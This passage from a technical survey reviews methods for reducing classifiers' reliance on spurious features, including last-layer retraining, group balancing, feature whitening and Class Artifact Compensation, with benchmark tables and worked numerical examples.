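| All neurons, classifier trained on balanced test images | 92.3 | 82.9 |

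The principal components help because the encoder shrinks the spurious directions, so most of the remaining variation is about the bird. Applying the same step directly to z lowered worst-group accuracy to 51.3%. The core part also gave better worst-group accuracy than the full vector on DINOv2, where deleting neurons had failed. Core and spurious information can thus be fairly separable along directions even when individual neurons mix them. Later concept-erasure methods also work with directions.

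The autoencoder is less impressive as a way of building a classifier. It needs group labels for all 4,795 training images, and any linear classifier on z_y is also a linear classifier on z, so the encoder only helps the fit find better weights. Darbinyan and colleagues call the last row of the table an upper bound, but it applies only to fitting without a penalty, as they did. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 88.7% with DFR on the features of an ImageNet network that had not been trained on the Waterbirds training set.

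### Separate subnetworks in controlled tasks

Results are more favourable in tasks where researchers define both features themselves. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) uses inputs whose values are +1 or −1. Some positions determine a core function f_c, others determine a spurious function f_s, and the rest are irrelevant. The label always equals f_c. It equals f_s with probability λ, so λ = 0.5 means no correlation and λ = 0.9 means that f_s disagrees with the label in 10% of examples.

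Qiu and colleagues used parity and staircase functions. A parity function multiplies its inputs together, so it is +1 if an even number of them are −1. A parity is of no use to a network until the network has found all the relevant positions, and the learning time grows exponentially with the number of positions, called the degree. A staircase function is the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on. Each term helps a network learn the next one, so staircases are much easier to learn than parities of the same degree. The degree therefore controls the complexity of each feature.

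The main experiments trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons and gave it new examples throughout. Qiu and colleagues measured how long the network took to reach a correlation of 0.95 with the core function on balanced data (97.5% accuracy). Simpler spurious features generally delayed this more, but even one nearly as complex as the core feature caused some delay. The strength of the spurious correlation had little effect up to a threshold, after which the delay grew sharply. The network still learned the core function perfectly at λ = 0.99 when data was unlimited, but the delay led to worse final performance when data was limited.

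A short calculation shows where the delay comes from. Suppose one part of the network has learned the spurious feature and gives probability λ to the class it indicates. On a majority example, the remaining error is 1 − λ, and these examples make up a share λ of the data. On a minority example, the error is λ and the share is 1 − λ. Each group then contributes to the core gradient with strength λ(1 − λ), compared with ½ · ½ = ¼ when there is no correlation. The core gradient therefore shrinks to this fraction of its normal size:

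4λ(1 − λ)

The fraction is 0.36 for λ = 0.9, 0.19 for λ = 0.95 and 0.04 for λ = 0.99. The simpler the spurious feature, the sooner the network learns it and the sooner this slowdown begins.

In the trained networks, nearly every hidden neuron had its larger weights either on the core positions or on the spurious ones. Few neurons switched from the spurious feature to the core one during training. Nobody can read the weights this way in image networks, so Qiu and colleagues fitted two separate last layers, one to predict the core feature and one to predict the spurious feature. Few neurons had large weights in both layers, which suggests that image networks also contain two largely separate subnetworks.

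The networks did not discard the spurious feature after learning the core one, except when the correlation was weak, at around λ = 0.6. Let γ_c and γ_s be the amounts that the core and spurious subnetworks add to the score of the class they indicate. The average loss is then:

−λ ln φ(γ_c + γ_s) − (1 − λ) ln φ(γ_c − γ_s), with φ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

For λ = 0.9, the best value of γ_s is 2.20 when γ_c is zero, and it falls only to about 1.10 as γ_c grows. The formula gives a limit of ½ ln(λ/(1 − λ)), not zero as Qiu and colleagues write. On balanced data, where λ = 0.5, the best value is zero for any γ_c. As this predicts, last-layer retraining on balanced data sharply reduced the weights on the spurious neurons relative to those on the core neurons, though it left the spurious neurons themselves unchanged.

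The experiments also showed that networks don't always learn the spurious feature first. With staircase functions, they learned both features at the same time. This is a problem for methods such as JTT, which look for minority groups among the mistakes a network makes early in training. On the staircase data and on a harder version of Dominoes, the examples these methods selected overlapped poorly with the true minority group, and giving them extra weight did not improve worst-group accuracy.

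These results show that ordinary training can produce separate subnetworks, but separation is easy in these tasks because core and spurious features depend on different parts of the input. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that real data may not have this property. A lesion and a patch also occupy different parts of a photograph, yet Le and colleagues found neurons that responded to both. The theoretical argument for why spurious features persist is also limited because it is based on the assumption that there are two separate subnetworks from the start.

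### Core information lost before the last layer

Reweighting also fails if the core information never reaches the last layer. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) calls the assumption that networks learn both kinds of feature and only weight them badly a tenuous one. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares networks trained on biased and clean data to measure each layer's contribution to the loss of accuracy, and finds that no single layer is responsible. Shallow layers contribute mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and deep layers mostly by losing the core one.

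If deep layers lose core features, earlier layers may still contain them. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore extended DFR to the features of all layers. They join the activations of every layer into one long vector and fit a linear classifier to balanced validation data. A group lasso penalty pushes all the weights of an unhelpful feature towards zero together. They then keep the small percentage of features with the largest weights and fit the final classifier to them on the same data.

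| Worst-group accuracy (%), mean ± standard deviation over five runs | DFR | All-layer DFR |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0 ± 0.7 | 88.6 ± 0.5 |
| Waterbirds | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.9 ± 0.5 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 67.3 ± 2.6 | 69.7 ± 1.8 |

The gain on HAM10000 is within the variation between runs. The gain on CelebA is clearer, but Kirichenko and colleagues had reported 88.3% on that dataset with ordinary DFR, so part of the gain may come from a weak baseline. Hameed and colleagues say there is no gain on Waterbirds because the dataset is easy and the pretrained features already do well on it.

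Most of the selected features came from the later layers. When Hameed and colleagues selected features on unbalanced data instead, more came from the early layers, which they attribute to strong spurious features there. This agrees with the layer-by-layer results from 2025. Some core information may be lost as the network processes its input, but the small gains suggest that the last layer still holds most of what a linear classifier can use on these datasets.

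### When removing a spurious feature lowers accuracy

Even a perfect separation would leave open whether a classifier should ignore the spurious part. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, showed that removal can increase the error even when the core features determine the label completely. Their smallest example has two core features, z₁ and z₂, and one spurious feature s:

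y = 2z₁ + 2z₂

s = z₁ + αz₂

The only training example is z = (1, 0), with s = 1 and y = 2, so it gives no information about how z₂ affects s or y. Many sets of weights fit this example, and Khani and Liang assume that training finds the one with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent does in linear models.

Without s, the solution is ŷ = 2z₁, and the sum of squares is 4. With s, training can split the weight and choose ŷ = z₁ + s, for a sum of 2. Substituting the definition of s gives:

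ŷ = z₁ + (z₁ + αz₂) = 2z₁ + αz₂

The spurious feature s lets the model estimate z₂. The true weight on z₂ is 2, while the model with s effectively uses α and the model without s uses 0. Removing s therefore increases the error whenever α is between 0 and 4. The model with s is exactly right when α = 2, but its error is twice that of the model without s when α = −2.

With more core features, removing the spurious feature s can help some groups and hurt others. If y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, the same training procedure gives implied weights of 2 for z₂, which is correct, and −2 for z₃, which has the wrong sign. Removing s changes both weights to 0, which hurts a group whose members differ mainly in z₂ and helps one whose members differ mainly in z₃. (The paper's text reverses these two effects.) Khani and Liang also prove that removing s is not guaranteed to reduce the error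 even when the dataset is balanced, meaning that s and y are independent.

Removing one spurious feature can also increase reliance on another. Suppose the target is still y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, the spurious features are s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃, and the model again trains only on an example with z₁ = 1 and the other core features at zero. With both spurious features available, each gets a weight of 2/3. Without s₂, the weight of s₁ rises to 1, and the implied weight on z₂ moves from −2 to −3, further from the true value of 2.

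Khani and Liang found similar effects in neural networks trained on 1,000 labelled images. On CelebA, the task was to recognise lipstick, and the full model also received a label for earrings as input.

| CelebA accuracy (%) | Share of the data | With earrings label | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Only earrings | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 |
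| Only lipstick | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 |

Removal lowered average accuracy by one point but raised worst-group accuracy by nearly 26 points, so it would count as a success by the field's usual measure. In a toxic comment classifier trained on 500 examples, removing identity terms lowered average accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. Accuracy fell by 40 points on toxic comments containing the word "gay" and rose by 19 points on non-toxic ones. The shift to another spurious feature was small in practice. Khani and Liang also removed hair colour from a CelebA model that used both hair colour and earrings, and accuracy on people with only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

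These experiments removed an attribute from a model's input, which is not quite the same as removing a direction from its learned features. For example, the photographs still showed the earrings. The problem also depends on scarce data, since on pairs of digits the gap between the two models shrank as the training set grew. Unlabelled images can also help. Khani and Liang had the full model label 50,000 of them, then trained a model on the results without giving it the earrings label. Average accuracy recovered to 83.2%, and accuracy on people with only earrings stayed at 58.7%.

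### Spurious features that do no harm

Removing a spurious feature is unnecessary if the network would ignore it anyway. Murali and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful if breaking its correlation with the label would make the label harder for the model to predict. They estimate difficulty by prediction depth. At each layer, a classifier labels an image by its nearest neighbours among the training images. The prediction depth is the first layer after which this label no longer changes, so easy images have a low depth.

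Murali and colleagues tested this on Dominoes images whose two halves always agreed in training. For each core feature, they trained a ResNet-18 once with a harder spurious feature and once with an easier one. They then blacked out the spurious top half to measure accuracy on the core feature alone.

| Core feature (mean depth) | Harder spurious feature (mean depth) | Core-only accuracy (%) | Easier spurious feature (mean depth) | Core-only accuracy (%) |
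|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat or dress (3.9) | Aeroplane or car (6.8) | 98.95 | Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | 50.75 |
| Two Japanese characters (5.0) | Aeroplane or car (6.8) | 98.30 | Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | 50.48 |
| Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | Aeroplane or car (6.8) | 99.5 | White patch (1.1) | 68.78 |

The spurious feature predicted the label perfectly in all six cases, so the correlation alone cannot explain the difference. With the white patch, accuracy varied by about 20 points between runs. Kirichenko and colleagues had pointed out that a black top half is an unusual input, but that does not explain why accuracy stayed above 98% whenever the spurious feature was harder than the core feature.

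The harm a spurious feature does also depends on the network's architecture. A white patch whose position indicates the class can mislead a network that is sensitive to position, but not one that processes small pieces of the image regardless of their position.

Chest drains in X-rays are a realistic example of a harmful spurious feature. A network trained to detect collapsed lungs had an area under the ROC curve of 0.94 when the patients with the condition had a drain and 0.74 when they did not. Many images had a low prediction depth after only one pass through the training data, which is suspicious for a task that is difficult even for radiologists. Heat maps of the early layers highlighted the drains. Core features can also be easy to learn, so a low prediction depth alone does not identify a spurious feature, and a person still has to judge what the early layers respond to.

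"Benign" may be too strong a word for features close to the boundary. Qiu and colleagues found that a spurious feature slowed learning of the core feature even when the two were almost equally complex. A network might eventually ignore such a spurious feature in its predictions but need more data to do so.

### Context for ambiguous objects

Backgrounds can also be useful. People recognise a blurred white shape on a desk as a keyboard partly because of the office around it. In *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023) tested networks both when backgrounds were misleading and when they were helpful. They pasted objects from ten classes onto coloured backgrounds in one dataset and onto photographs of scenes in the other. The first test showed clear objects on mismatched backgrounds. The second used matching backgrounds throughout, but blur, fog or other distortions made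 the objects hard to recognise.

Across 170 networks for each dataset, those that were more accurate on mismatched backgrounds were usually less accurate on distorted objects. The correlation was −0.94 with coloured backgrounds and −0.88 with scenes. Group DRO and four similar methods improved accuracy on mismatched backgrounds. All five lowered accuracy on distorted objects with coloured backgrounds, and four did so with scenes. The distorted-object test favours reliance on the background by design, since the background always indicates the right class.

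Ying and colleagues argue that a network should represent object and background in separate subspaces, giving the object a large weight and the background a small one. With the weights (2, 0.5) from the earlier example, the bird determines the prediction whenever it is clear. If the bird is too blurred to give any core signal and the background is water, the score is 0.5, and the prediction is still right because of the background. With a background weight of zero, the prediction would be no better than chance.

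To test the effect of separation, they rotated the features of trained networks so that the object and background subspaces overlapped more. On the scene dataset, accuracy fell from 43.2% to 35.3% on mismatched backgrounds but rose from 82.5% to 87.4% on distorted objects. Separation therefore made the networks less dependent on the background, but also less accurate when the background was the better clue.

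They also trained networks on two more kinds of image: objects on random backgrounds, labelled with the object, and backgrounds with the object blacked out, labelled with the background. On scenes, this raised accuracy over ERM in both tests, from 35.4% to 36.8% with mismatched backgrounds and from 71.9% to 73.9% with distorted objects. On coloured backgrounds, accuracy rose from 29.1% to 43.0% in the mismatched-background test but fell from 95.2% to 92.0% in the distorted-object test.

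## Why retraining works, and how few labels it needs, from 2023

DFR needs a held-out set with balanced groups, so someone has to label the groups. From 2023, researchers tried to get the same benefit without those labels. Some attempts worked even with held-out data as unbalanced as the training set. This was hard to explain, so later work looked for the cause of the gain.

### Balancing classes instead of groups

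In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar balanced the retraining data by class instead of by group. Their class-balanced retraining keeps the feature extractor fixed and refits the last layer on held-out data, sampling every class equally often. It needs class labels for the held-out data but no group labels, even for tuning.

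They refitted on half of each validation set. In the table, class-balanced ERM trains the whole network on the training and refitting data together. The DFR scores come from their own version of DFR.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 |
| Last-layer retraining, no balancing | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
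| Last-layer retraining, classes balanced | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| DFR, groups balanced | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

Class balancing matched DFR on Waterbirds and nearly did so on CivilComments, but not on the other two datasets. Group sizes may explain the difference. The next table shows how much of the refitting data comes from one difficult group in each dataset, calculated from the validation group sizes.

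| Share of refitting data (%) | Waterbirds on land | Blond men (CelebA) | Toxic comments mentioning an identity | Entailments with a negation (MultiNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 11.1 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| Classes balanced | 25 | 3.0 | 29 | 0.7 |
| Groups balanced | 25 | 25 | 25 | 16.7 |

The Waterbirds validation set already has balanced backgrounds, so balancing the classes also balances the groups, and the 92.6% is effectively a DFR result. On CivilComments, class balancing happens to bring each of the four groups to between 19% and 31% of the data. On CelebA, blond men remain rare even after class balancing, and MultiNLI's classes were already equal in size.

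Retraining can give a large gain without perfect group balance. LaBonte and colleagues started with a balanced refitting set and replaced some of the worst-group examples with others from the same class. On CelebA, they cut the blond men from 92 to 23 and raised the blond women from 92 to 161. Averaged over the four datasets, keeping a quarter of the worst-group examples gave 67% of the balanced set's improvement over ordinary ERM.

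LaBonte and colleagues also split a single dataset at random, trained the network on 95% of it with balanced classes, and refitted the last layer on the other 5%, again with balanced classes. Both parts had the same group imbalance, and they did no tuning. Compared with class-balanced ERM on all the data, this raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points. It helped on every dataset except MultiNLI, where the network seemed to need the extra training data. They called the gain a "free lunch" and did not explain it.

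### SELF: choosing examples by disagreement

LaBonte and colleagues developed selective last-layer finetuning (SELF) to close the gap on CelebA and MultiNLI. SELF compares the outputs f(x) and g(x) for each held-out example x and selects the n examples where they differ most. It then adjusts the existing last layer on these examples, with classes balanced, because fitting a new layer to so few examples would risk overfitting.

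There are four versions:

- Misclassification compares the network's prediction with the true label.
- Early-stop misclassification does the same for a copy of the network saved early in training.
- Dropout disagreement compares the network with itself when some last-layer inputs are randomly switched off.
- Early-stop disagreement compares the finished network with its early copy.

The disagreement versions need class labels only for the selected examples, which can number as few as 20. Early-stop disagreement used less than 3% of the held-out class labels.

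The two-feature example from the start, with waterbird and water each equal to +1, shows why disagreement can find minority examples. Suppose the early copy has weights (0.5, 1.5) and the finished network has weights (2, 1). For a waterbird on water, their scores are 2 and 3, or probabilities of 0.88 and 0.95. For a waterbird on land, the scores are −1 and 1, or probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. The disagreement is therefore 0.07 on the majority example and 0.46 on the minority one, and swapping the two models' weights would not change it. LaBonte and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that for a linear model with core, spurious and irrelevant features, disagreement is higher on minority examples whichever model relies more on the spurious feature.

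| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 91.1 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 65.0 |
| Misclassification | 92.6 | 83.0 | 62.7 | 72.2 |
| Early-stop misclassification | 92.2 | 80.4 | 65.8 | 73.3 |
| Dropout disagreement | 92.3 | 85.7 | 69.9 | 68.7 |
| Early-stop disagreement | 93.0 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.7 |

Early-stop disagreement had the best average and came within about 3 points of DFR on every dataset. Misclassification did badly on CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy falls during training, so an early copy's mistakes don't reliably identify minority-group examples. Misclassified examples can also be mislabelled or too hard. On MultiNLI, the adjusted last layer sometimes got none of its selected examples right, yet the misclassification versions scored highest there. LaBonte and colleagues conclude that properties of the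 selected data other than group balance may also matter.

### Automatic Feature Reweighting

Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, keep all the held-out examples but weight them differently. (This Qiu is not the Qiu of *Complexity Matters*.) Their method, AFR, trains a network with ERM on 80% of the training set. It then gives each example i in the remaining 20% the weight:

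μ_i = β_{y_i}·e^(−γ·p̂_i) / Σ_j β_{y_j}·e^(−γ·p̂_j)

Here p̂_i is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, and β_y is one divided by the number of refitting examples in class y. The setting γ controls how strongly the weights depend on the predictions. With γ = 0, the weights only balance the classes. With γ = 4, and ignoring β_y, a confident mistake (p̂ = 0) has weight 1, an undecided prediction (p̂ = 0.5) has weight 0.14, and a confident correct prediction (p̂ = 1) has weight 0.02. AFR therefore gives more weight to confident mistakes than to examples the network is unsure about.

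AFR then refits the last layer W, starting from its original value Ŵ:

minimise over W: Σ_i μ_i·ℓ(W; x_i, y_i) + λ·‖W − Ŵ‖²

The second term keeps the new layer close to the old one, which limits overfitting and protects accuracy on the majority groups. JTT has to stop training its first network early, because a fully trained one makes almost no mistakes on its own training data. AFR doesn't need to stop early because it uses the network's mistakes on new data. On average, it added 6% to ERM's training time, compared with 205% for JTT.

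| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 | 4.4 |
| AFR | 90.4 | 82.0 | 73.4 | 68.7 | 56.0 |
| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 | 59.8 |

The X-ray task is to detect pneumonia in images from two sources, with the source as the spurious attribute. AFR's gain on this task came with a drop in average accuracy from 95.3% to 70.1%. The CivilComments scores are not comparable with those of LaBonte and colleagues, who merged all the identities into one attribute.

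On Waterbirds with γ = 4.4, the total weights of the four groups were 23%, 15%, 31% and 31%, close to the ideal 25% each. On CelebA, no value of γ came close to balancing the groups, because the network also makes many mistakes on blond women, who far outnumber blond men. A weighting that favours mistakes therefore gives most of the extra weight to the women. With group-balanced weights, the same refit reached 86%.

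A better formula would probably not fix this. Qiu and colleagues trained a small neural network to find the most balanced weights possible from the class label and the first network's predictions. It could not balance CelebA either, and its weights also fell roughly exponentially with p̂. Balancing the data requires other information, such as group labels.

### Group labels in the tuning

None of these methods fits its last layer to group labels, but SELF and AFR use them to choose their settings.

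| Method | Labels for fitting the last layer | Group labels for tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced retraining | Class labels for the held-out set | None |
| SELF, early-stop disagreement | Class labels for the selected examples, as few as 20 | Half the validation set |
| AFR | Class labels for 20% of the training set | Validation set |
| DFR | Group labels for the held-out set | Part of the validation set |

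Tuning may need very few labels. LaBonte and colleagues report that SELF still works with 1% of its tuning labels. On Waterbirds, AFR achieved nearly its full gain with group labels for only five images, while DFR fitted to the same five did worse than ERM. Five images are too few to estimate worst-group accuracy well, so AFR probably succeeded because its settings hardly matter on this dataset, where it beat ERM for every γ from 0 to 30. With more labels, DFR overtook AFR on CelebA.

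Tuning might account for part of SELF's advantage. On CelebA, SELF with random examples scored 80.2%, against 73.7% for class-balanced retraining, even though random selection does not favour blond men. The two methods differ in how they fit the layer, how many examples they use, and how they were tuned. SELF's settings, including the number of examples, were chosen with group labels. The random version varied by 6.4 points between runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

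### Neural collapse and implicit bias

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues revisited the free-lunch result in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025). They first suspected that a combination of two known effects explained it.

Neural collapse is the tendency of the feature vectors in each class to shrink towards a single point, the class mean, late in training. It occurs on the training data but not on new data. Hill and colleagues measure it by:

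NC₁ = (1/C)·tr(Σ_A·Σ_R†)

Here C is the number of classes, Σ_A is the covariance of the feature vectors around their class means, and Σ_R is the covariance of the class means. The symbol † marks a generalised inverse, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Roughly, NC₁ is the variation within classes divided by the variation between them, and it is zero when the collapse is complete.

Implicit bias is a training procedure's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. When a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the max-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples.

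The hypothesis is that majority examples dominate the class means, so a last layer trained on collapsed features learns to separate typical waterbirds on water from typical landbirds on land. The features of held-out images have not collapsed, so gradient descent on them would find the max-margin classifier, which earlier theory had linked to good worst-group accuracy under certain conditions.

The evidence did not support either half of the hypothesis. NC₁ fell in the first few passes through the data, then levelled off and remained well above zero even after more than three times the usual training. It was also similar on training and held-out data for all four datasets.

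This test has a weakness because it appears to measure features before the network averages them over positions in the image. For ResNet-50, the measured vectors have 100,352 entries, which matches 2,048 features at each of 49 positions. A bird can appear anywhere, so these longer vectors may vary a good deal even if h(x) has partly collapsed.

The test of implicit bias does not depend on that choice. The refitted layer had still not reached the max-margin classifier after ten times the usual number of steps. Theory predicts this slow convergence, with a worst-case gap that shrinks as ln(ln t)/ln t after t steps. That expression is 0.28 after a thousand steps and 0.19 after a million. A group's smallest margin on the held-out data also predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

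### Better group balance explains most of the gain

Hill and colleagues then varied the group balance, setting the ratio of minority to majority examples to values between 0.05 and 1 separately for the training and refitting data. They kept the classes balanced and the amount of data in each stage constant. To make the comparison fair, they also gave the ERM networks the refitting data.

Retraining clearly improved on ERM only when the refitting data had better group balance than the ERM training data, and it hurt performance when the balance was worse. MultiNLI was a partial exception because its worst-group accuracy fell as the group ratio approached 1. Earlier work had found that the best mixture for this dataset contains more majority than minority examples. Experiments with a transformer on Waterbirds and CelebA gave similar results.

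The benefit of retraining disappeared when neither stage used class balancing. On all four datasets, retraining on equally unbalanced data was then either worse than ERM or within one standard deviation of it.

Much of the apparent gain in the earlier results came from a weak baseline. LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes by sampling rare ones more often, which can badly reduce worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments when the whole network is trained this way. Refitting the last layer restored the lost accuracy. Class-balanced retraining could recover the accuracy of the best class-balanced ERM network even when its own first stage had been balanced badly.

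Hill and colleagues attribute the Waterbirds result to the balanced validation set. This explains the 92.6%, but apparently not the gain LaBonte and colleagues also reported when they split only the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, three combinations of balancing methods did beat every ERM network by at least one standard deviation. With so many combinations tested, a few such results could be due to chance.

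Hill and colleagues conclude that class-balanced retraining and AFR work mainly because they indirectly balance the groups, and that DFR probably sets an upper limit on how well methods without group labels can perform. That limit does not seem strict, since early-stop misclassification scored 73.3% on MultiNLI, against 70.8% for DFR in the same study. This fits the finding that equal groups are not the best mixture for MultiNLI.

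### Whitening the features

The group balance of the data is not the only thing that determines the last layer's weights. The scale of the features matters too, as Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show. Whitening is a linear transformation that gives the features mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction and removes all correlations between them. If U holds the directions of the principal components and Λ their variances (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix), the whitened features are:

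z = Λ^(−1/2)·Uᵀ·(h(x) − mean of h)

A penalty on the squared weights favours directions with large variance. If v_k is the weight on whitened direction k, the usual penalty on the original features equals Σ_k v_k²/λ_k, so a given v_k adds less to the penalty when the direction's variance λ_k is larger. After whitening, the penalty is Σ_k v_k², which no longer depends on the variance.

Suppose a core feature is ±1 and a spurious feature is ±5 and agrees with the label in 90% of examples. Adding 1 to the score takes a weight of 1 on the core feature but only 0.2 on the spurious one. The squared weights are 1 and 0.04, so a penalty on squared weights is 25 times smaller for the spurious feature. The table shows the solution when the probe minimises the average logistic loss plus 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights.

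| Features given to the probe | Core contribution | Spurious contribution | Score, majority example | Score, minority example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 1.56 | 2.31 | −0.80 |
| Each rescaled to variance 1 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 1.56 | 0.40 |
| Whitened | 1.18 | 0 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

Rescaling alone is enough to classify the minority examples correctly here, since a positive score is correct. Whitening also removes the correlation between the two features. With whitened features, the penalty equals 0.1 times the average squared score, which discourages the probe from using the spurious feature to raise majority scores further.

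Stopping early has a similar effect. When the weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent changes the core and spurious contributions in the ratio 0.5 to 10 on the original features, 0.5 to 0.4 after rescaling, and 0.5 to 0 after whitening. A probe trained on the original features and stopped soon after the start would therefore rely almost entirely on the spurious feature.

Whitening removes the spurious contribution completely in this example only because the core feature is always right. Holstege and colleagues derive the limiting weights for noisy features. If the correlation is still 90% and the noise in each feature is as large as the signal, their formula gives average contributions of about 0.40 from the core feature and 0.24 from the spurious one.

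Rescaling each neuron separately can also fail in a real network, because many neurons may carry the same cue. If 25 neurons all equal the same background signal of ±1, each already has variance 1, so rescaling leaves them unchanged. But a probe can spread its weight over all of them, which makes the penalty as low as for a single feature of ±5. Whitening removes this advantage by treating the 25 neurons as one direction.

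### What whitening gained

Holstege and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Waterbirds and CelebA and on BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI. They fitted penalised logistic regression to the training features and chose the strength of the penalty by class-balanced validation accuracy, so neither step used group labels. Their Waterbirds validation set kept the spurious correlation, with 13 waterbirds on land instead of the usual 133, so they did not choose the penalty on group-balanced data.

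On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over the original features and by 23.6 points over features rescaled one by one. It also gave a statistically significant gain over both on CelebA, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. Newer transformers gave similar results, except that rescaling did as well as whitening on CelebA.

Whitening made the probes rely less on high-variance directions on all three datasets, including MultiNLI, where accuracy did not improve. The method assumes that the spurious features have the larger variance, which may not be true of negation words. Whitening can also magnify noise when there are about as many features as examples, because some directions then have almost no variance in the sample. Holstege and colleagues reduce this problem with an adjusted covariance estimate.

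Combining whitening with DFR and AFR improved both methods on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on CelebA or MultiNLI. The gain for DFR may depend on the unusual validation set, in which each balanced subsample has only 52 images, about a tenth of the usual number.

### Balance and geometry

The findings of Hill et al. and Holstege et al. are compatible because they concern different parts of the fitting problem. Group balance changes how much the spurious feature helps reduce the loss, and whitening changes how easily the probe can use that feature. Refitting on new data with the same balance and features changes neither, which is consistent with the finding that it brings no reliable gain.

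In the two-feature example, the best weight on the spurious feature is zero when the data are balanced, so that feature's variance no longer matters. Whitening should therefore help most when the groups are unbalanced, or when a balanced set is so small that chance patterns affect the fit. This agrees with whitening's large gain for ordinary probes on Waterbirds and its small or absent gains after DFR on other datasets.

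Both balance and geometry can improve worst-group accuracy, but the evidence for balance is broader. Hill and colleagues varied balance directly on four datasets, while whitening improved the ordinary probe on two of three datasets. Neither study varied both factors together, so their relative contributions are unknown.

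## Feedback as concepts and words, from 2022

Balancing the groups and whitening the features both weaken a spurious feature without anyone naming it. A person can also name a concept the network should ignore, such as a watermark on a photograph. The method then has to find that concept in the network, usually as a concept direction, which is the direction the activations move when the concept appears in the input.

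### Class Artifact Compensation

In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019, published in a journal in 2022), Anders, Weber and colleagues proposed two ways to remove such a direction, under the name Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). They call a spurious feature an artefact if it appears in only one or a few classes. The title refers to a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the examiner's body language.

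To find artefacts, they cluster the heat maps of all the training images in a class and have a person look at the most distinct clusters. On ImageNet, this revealed watermarks on photographs of cartons, and mannequin heads in photographs of stoles. The person's judgement matters because a distinct cluster isn't always an artefact. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct clusters showed valid examples, and only the third showed a spurious cue, bare male torsos.

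The clusters supply examples with and without the artefact. Anders and colleagues train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from their activations a(x) at some layer, and use its weights, scaled to length 1, as the concept direction v. Both methods then apply the same formula:

a′(x) = a(x) − (v·a(x))·v + (v·z)·v

The second term removes whatever the example has along v, and the third puts a fixed amount back. The two methods differ in the reference point z and in what happens next:

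- Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) sets z to the average of the examples without the artefact. It applies the formula to every input when the network is in use and needs no further training.
- Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) sets z to the average of the examples with the artefact. It applies the formula to random training examples from all classes and continues training, so the artefact no longer indicates the class.

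When applied to the penultimate layer, P-ClArC amounts to replacing the last layer. A class with weights w gets the weights w − (w·v)·v and a new constant. Like DFR, P-ClArC therefore changes the weights on existing features, but it does so using only v and z, not the class labels.

That can go wrong, as the earlier two-feature example with weights (1, 2) shows. If land counts as "no artefact", P-ClArC sets the spurious feature to −1 for every image. Waterbirds then score 1 − 2 = −1 and landbirds −1 − 2 = −3, so the classifier labels every bird a landbird. Setting the feature to 0 instead would give scores of 1 and −1, which classify both correctly. A-ClArC avoids this problem because training can adjust the weights to the changed features.

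A-ClArC freezes the layers up to the chosen one. Otherwise, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the network could learn a new representation in which the artefact no longer lies along v.

Anders and colleagues first tested the augmentation idea by colouring 20% of the examples of one MNIST digit. When they coloured every test image, some networks' accuracy fell to 10%. After they trained the networks further with colour added to all classes, every network performed nearly as well as on the ordinary test images, where accuracy was about 99%. On 100 ImageNet classes, adding the artefacts to the pixels helped with conspicuous ones, such as the cutting pattern of jigsaw puzzles, but made little difference for a watermark on garbage trucks.

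In feature space, A-ClArC did far better than ordinary fine-tuning on all four artefacts tested. But this test added the same direction v that training had used, so it could not show whether v represented the right concept. Heat maps suggested that it did for three of the artefacts, but the network still relied on much of the fourth, the coloured pattern on ocarinas.

### Plasters on skin lesions

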